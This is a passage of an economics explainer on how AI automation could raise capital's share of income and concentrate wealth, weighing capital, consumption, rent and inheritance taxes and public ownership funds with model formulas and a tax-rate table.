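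Their reason is that production has needed both workers and machines. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each unit earned less and wages rose. Most estimates support this view, as does a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. But if robots can use the hammers, more capital no longer lowers its own return, and capital's share of income approaches 100%.

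The first effect on inequality comes only from capital's larger share of income. In the United States, the Gini coefficient is about 42 for income before redistribution and 75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 75. But poorer Americans hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation, and the Gini for stock ownership is above 90. Trammell and Patel suggest that the income Gini could reach 95. The highest recorded in any country is 63, in South Africa in 2014.

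Moll and colleagues found that this direct effect was small in American data for 1980, when the top 1% of earners received 15% of capital income. It could be much larger if the gains went mainly to shareholders. According to Federal Reserve figures that Bayraktar cites, the wealthiest 1% of Americans held about half of all corporate shares and mutual funds in late 2025, while the bottom half held 1.1%. If nearly all income came from owning companies, roughly half of it would go to the wealthiest 1%, even if ownership didn't change and the return on wealth didn't rise.

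Inequality would then continue to grow if some people saved more than others or had access to better investments. Trammell and Patel point out that many AI companies are private, so most people cannot invest in them. Private firms' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. They acknowledge that this trend could reverse if AI made private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool. The effect of unequal saving would be harder to avoid. Before full automation, extra saving by the rich holds down the return, as in Straub's model. Afterwards it would no longer do so, and the wealth gap between those who saved most and everyone else would keep widening.

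The mechanism in "Uneven Growth" depends on dissipation shocks, which Trammell and Patel expect to become rarer if AI makes the world more stable or lets people control their wealth for longer. If there were no shocks and all households saved and invested alike, their fortunes would grow at the same rate and the existing wealth ranking would become permanent. Trammell and Patel's scenario requires only that the return stay high as capital accumulates, not that it rise.

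Their argument extends to inequality between countries, which "Uneven Growth" does not cover. Poor countries have been able to catch up by importing machines and making their workers more productive. If workers were no longer needed, each country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it already had. Wossnig finds a related effect, in which a country pays foreign companies for AI and foreigners come to own about 70% of its capital over time.

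All of this depends on labor no longer being a bottleneck. Trammell and Patel accept that if some important goods and services still required people, demand for labor could become enormous and its share of income might even rise. They consider this unlikely in the long run because automating all work would be so valuable. But AI could do most work long before it could do everything. If workers still received half of net income at that stage, the top 1% would receive about 10% of income under the baseline formula, compared with 63% if workers received only a tenth.

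## What does the work imply for taxing capital?

"Uneven Growth" includes a tax on capital income in its extended model, although it is not a study of tax policy. The government takes a fixed percentage of what households earn on business capital and bonds, and pays the revenue back to everyone in equal amounts. In this model a lower tax raises inequality at the top, just as automation does, so a higher tax should be able to offset automation's effect.

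### Capital's after-tax share

Moll and colleagues show that automation, markups and capital taxes all affect top fortunes through one quantity, the share of national income that owners of capital keep after tax:

capital's after-tax share = (1 − tax rate) × [capital share / m + (m − 1) / m]

Here m is price divided by cost, so it equals 1.2 when firms charge 20% more than their costs. The capital share is capital's share of those costs. The first term in the brackets is what firms pay to use machines and buildings, as a fraction of output, and the second is their profit. Owners receive both, and the tax applies to the total. Without a markup, m is 1, profits disappear, and the formula is the capital share times the fraction that owners keep.

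When this quantity rises, the return gap widens and top fortunes grow faster, whatever the cause. A government could therefore cancel automation's effect on those fortunes by raising the tax until the after-tax share returns to its original level. The table shows the tax rates needed to keep that share at 0.345, its 1980 level. Moll and colleagues did not produce this illustration, but it follows their calibration in assuming no markup and no initial tax.

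| Capital share | 0.345 (1980) | 0.428 (2014) | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on capital income | none | 19% | 51% | 62% |
| Wages, as a share of output | 66% | 57% | 30% | 10% |
| Equal payments, as a share of output | none | 8% | 36% | 56% |

The tax works because wages and payments together always come to about 65.5% of output. A household that loses its fortune to a dissipation shock starts again with its wages and its payment, so households as a whole have as large a share of income to rebuild from as they did in 1980. The payments would also let households start again under full automation, when they would have no wages and otherwise could never rebuild.

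The rates look low partly because the formula applies the tax to all income from capital, including the part that covers depreciation. Governments usually let owners deduct depreciation. If the return after tax stays at 6.5% and depreciation at 5%, raising the same revenue with that deduction requires rates of about 30%, 65% and 74%. The required rate is also higher if capital is already taxed. A country that already taxed capital at 25% would need a rate of 40% in the second column, instead of 19%.

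Rachel's own AI scenarios would require a much lower tax. In the pessimistic one, owners' share of output before tax rises from 42% to 48%, and a 13% tax would reverse this. In the milder scenario, a 4% tax would be enough.

### What the tax costs

The tax makes saving less rewarding, so households build less capital. In the 2022 calibration, automation raised both the return to wealth and the amount of capital per unit of output. With a 19% tax, neither would rise. Under the paper's production function, output and wages before any payments would both be about 10% lower than with the same automation and no tax. Automation raised output by only 11%, so the tax would eliminate most of the gain.

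Many workers would still gain from the tax, because they receive the revenue. If every automated task stays automated, a household with an average wage and no wealth would have about 3% more than without the tax. One with half the average wage would have 16% more, and one with twice the average wage would have about 3% less.

Owners of wealth would bear only about a quarter of the tax. Their return would fall by 0.7 percentage points, while firms' cost of using capital would rise from 12.2% to 14.3% a year, which would lower wages. Owners would bear more if capital supply were less responsive than the calibration assumes. In the representative-household model, they would eventually bear none of the tax, because saving would fall until the after-tax return was back at its old level.

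More expensive capital would also discourage automation. In the calibration, a worker initially cost 30% more than a machine in the tasks that firms automated. With the tax, capital would cost 24% more to use than in 1980 and average wages would be roughly a tenth lower, which more than removes the machine's cost advantage. Firms would return some tasks to workers, and a smaller tax would be enough. This effect matters less for AI that can do a job at a tenth of a worker's cost.

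The model therefore shows that a tax can offset the rise in concentration, but not that this tax is the best policy, or that offsetting the whole rise is a sensible aim. Moll and colleagues leave the best way to tax capital income and wealth to later work, and suggest their model would be useful for studying it.

### What Rachel has proposed

Rachel does not appear to have proposed a tax on AI or on capital. In a short summary of the 2022 research, the three co-authors said they wanted to study policies that would soften technology's effects on those who lose from it while preserving its overall benefits. They did not name any specific policies.

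Rachel's most specific tax proposal is a tax on advertising revenue. In October 2026 Rachel presented separate work on products that companies give away in exchange for people's attention. The abstract, in RFBerlin's *Lukasz Rachel (University College London)*, describes an economy that underinvests in such products and underinvests even more in other kinds of innovation. Since 2000, the attention economy has grown largely at the expense of that other innovation. Rachel proposes combining the tax with a subsidy for all research, which would raise welfare by over 3%. The aim is to improve innovation, and the abstract does not mention inequality or the return to wealth.

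### A global tax on capital

Other economists have made proposals specifically for AI. None of the main proposals depends on the mechanism in "Uneven Growth", but the mechanism affects how well each would work.

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive global tax on capital. They argue that once AI can do all work, almost nothing else could keep inequality from becoming extreme. Their argument rests on the rich saving more and having access to better investments, so it would hold even if automation never raised the return to wealth.

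They accept that the tax would do more harm than capital taxes do now. Today, long-run growth comes mainly from better technology, so lower saving makes a country poorer without permanently slowing its growth. Under full automation, growth would come from building more machines, and a tax that discouraged saving would reduce the growth rate.

Partly for this reason, they would tax large inheritances especially heavily and subsidize small ones. About half of what people leave behind is money they meant to spend if they lived longer, so an inheritance tax probably discourages less saving than other taxes on capital. Taxes on land and other natural resources would discourage even less saving, but income from those resources is at most about 5% of global income.

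The 2022 model complicates the case for inheritance taxes. The frequency of dissipation shocks cancels out of the tail index, so breaking up fortunes more often would not by itself reduce concentration. The return to wealth would rise, making the surviving fortunes grow faster. In that model, an inheritance tax reduces inequality only if the government shares out the proceeds.

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that a capital tax would hurt workers for as long as production still needs them. Savers want a return of perhaps 3–5% a year after depreciation. If a tax pushes the return below that, they stop accumulating capital until it is scarce enough for the return to recover, and by then workers have less equipment and lower wages. AI could make this worse because when machines replace people easily, the return falls only slowly as capital accumulates, so a given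 tax prevents more investment.

Albrecht also doubts that labor's share of income will fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to be perfect substitutes for people in everything, or the return on capital would have to stay above what savers require no matter how much capital they built. Rapid progress makes the second condition less likely because it makes last year's equipment obsolete. Capital's share might instead settle at 60% or 70%, and a tax on capital could then still lower wages.

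The 2022 model supports Albrecht on wages, since most of the tax in the example above falls on workers through lower wages. But Albrecht's long-run benchmark assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at a fixed return, and Moll and colleagues reject that assumption. Whether workers lose overall also depends on how the government uses the revenue. The objection is strong if the revenue pays for something workers do not value, but much weaker if the government returns it in equal payments.

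Capital flight seems a harder problem. Trammell and Patel consider an investor with equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of which raises its tax. If the investor puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much capital after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return, which they think rapid automation might make possible. Factories that need no workers can also go almost anywhere. Graphics processors, the chips that run most AI, lose around 30% of their value each year, so their owners can leave a country by buying replacements elsewhere.

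Trammell and Patel therefore think the tax needs international coordination, and that automation will make coordination harder. Large countries can put pressure on today's tax havens because the havens' economies are small, but a haven that attracted enough automated industry could outgrow the countries trying to punish it. The rates in the table above are for a closed economy, in which nobody can move capital abroad. A single country that imposed them would probably lose far more investment than a closed economy would.

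### Consumption and monopoly profits

In *Public finance in the age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely mainly on taxes other than those on capital as long as people remain the main consumers of what the economy produces. They distinguish between the normal return on an investment, which is the least an investor would accept, and rents, which are anything above that. Taxing the normal return discourages investment, but taxing rents does not, because the investment is still worth making.

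They would raise most revenue from consumption as wages shrink. A constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on existing wealth, so it doesn't discourage saving. A tax on the normal return would supplement the consumption tax if people found ways around it.

The same distinction determines which AI taxes they accept. A tax on AI services that households buy is a kind of consumption tax. A tax on the chips or robots that firms use makes investment more expensive, so they would save it for a later stage in which AI systems use much of the economy's output for their own purposes. In a simple model of that stage, the best yearly tax on AI capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4% of the capital's value. That would take more than half of a 6.5% return, though returns might be much higher by then.

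The higher return in "Uneven Growth" counts as a normal return under this definition, because without it households would not rebuild the capital that dissipation shocks destroy. A tax only on rents would therefore not apply to the part of the return that automation adds. Korinek and Lockwood's model cannot capture this effect because it has no dissipation shocks.

A consumption tax, however, would weaken the mechanism. Suppose the government in the baseline model taxes consumption at a rate t and pays out the revenue equally. The return becomes:

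r = ρ + pσ × (net capital share) / (1 + t)

A 25% tax would cut the gap between the return and the discount rate by at least a fifth, and the tail index would fall in proportion. The capital stock would grow, because households save part of the payments and will hold more capital at a lower return. This result is in neither paper and depends on the model's assumption that poor and rich households save in the same way. If poorer households spent their whole payment, capital would grow less or not at all.

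Another reason Trammell and Patel prefer a tax on capital is that the rich could postpone their spending until a later government lowered the consumption tax. In the meantime, they would keep their capital and the power that comes with it. If large investors also earn higher returns, a flat consumption tax only slows the concentration of ownership.

Taxing rents avoids the damage to investment, but governments have to identify them first. A high profit may be a rent, or it may be the reward for a risky investment that succeeded. Korinek and Lockwood describe a tax that would, in theory, isolate rents by letting firms deduct all investment immediately but not interest. The tax would also have to treat losses the same way as gains, which is difficult in practice.

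Rents may also be too small when workers first need help. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, study an economy in which some workers compete with AI and others build it. As AI improves, the workers who compete with it earn less and those who build it earn more. They cite "Uneven Growth" among earlier research on automation, but their model includes wages but not wealth, so their conclusions do not depend on the return mechanism.

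If a single company controls AI, it charges more and hires fewer people than competing companies would. Taxing part of its profit doesn't change its decisions, because the choice that gives the largest profit before tax also gives the largest after tax. But in Jackson and Kanik's example, even the company's entire profit couldn't make up for the lost wages until AI became about six times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. Before then, the government would also have to tax the people who build AI.

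Their model takes the technology as given, so it may understate the risk of taxing profits. Companies spend billions on research in the hope of large profits later, and some of what looks like a rent may be the normal return on that research. Jackson and Kanik leave open whether monopolies speed up AI development enough to justify the harm they cause.

### Sharing ownership

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) give the broadest comparison of policies, in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*. They expect that once AI can do every essential task, the scarce input will be the hardware it runs on, and that almost all income will go to the owners of computers and robots. A tax on tokens, the units of text that AI models process, might help at first but would apply to a shrinking part of the economy. The effect of a basic income depends on who pays for it.

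They favor two policies. One is a basic income that is funded by capital taxes and rises with capital income. The other is universal basic capital, which gives everyone an unsellable share of the capital stock. Both spread the income from capital, but only universal basic capital spreads ownership. Under the tax-funded basic income, a small group still owns the machines and has good reason to hide them, move them abroad or lobby for lower payments.

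Growiec and colleagues cite the 2022 paper only for its prediction that the labor share will fall. They assume that, without new policies, capital stays as unequally distributed as it is now, which rules out the return mechanism. The main weakness of their comparison is that it leaves out how saving responds to taxes. A tax on capital income close to 100% would produce nearly equal incomes in their framework, but in the 2022 model it would leave the economy with almost no capital.

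The return mechanism strengthens the case for shared ownership. Suppose a public fund in the baseline model owns a fraction s of all capital and pays out its earnings equally. The return is then:

r = ρ + pσ × (1 − s) × (net capital share)

The fund never suffers a dissipation shock, so households have less capital to rebuild and need a smaller reward for doing so. This lowers the return on capital, so firms use more of it, whereas a capital income tax would lead them to use less. But to keep the return at its level when the net capital share is 0.2, the fund would have to own 60% of all capital if the net capital share rose to 0.5, and 78% if it rose to 0.9.

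The calculation also assumes that the government already owns its stake. Buying one takes taxes or borrowing, and forcing companies to hand over shares would discourage investment if owners expected it to happen again. Korinek and Lockwood recommend setting up public funds and spreading ownership of AI companies before AI displaces most labor, as insurance against uncertainty about how far the technology will go. Buying early would be cheaper if investors still underestimate AI, but a poor investment if they already overestimate it.
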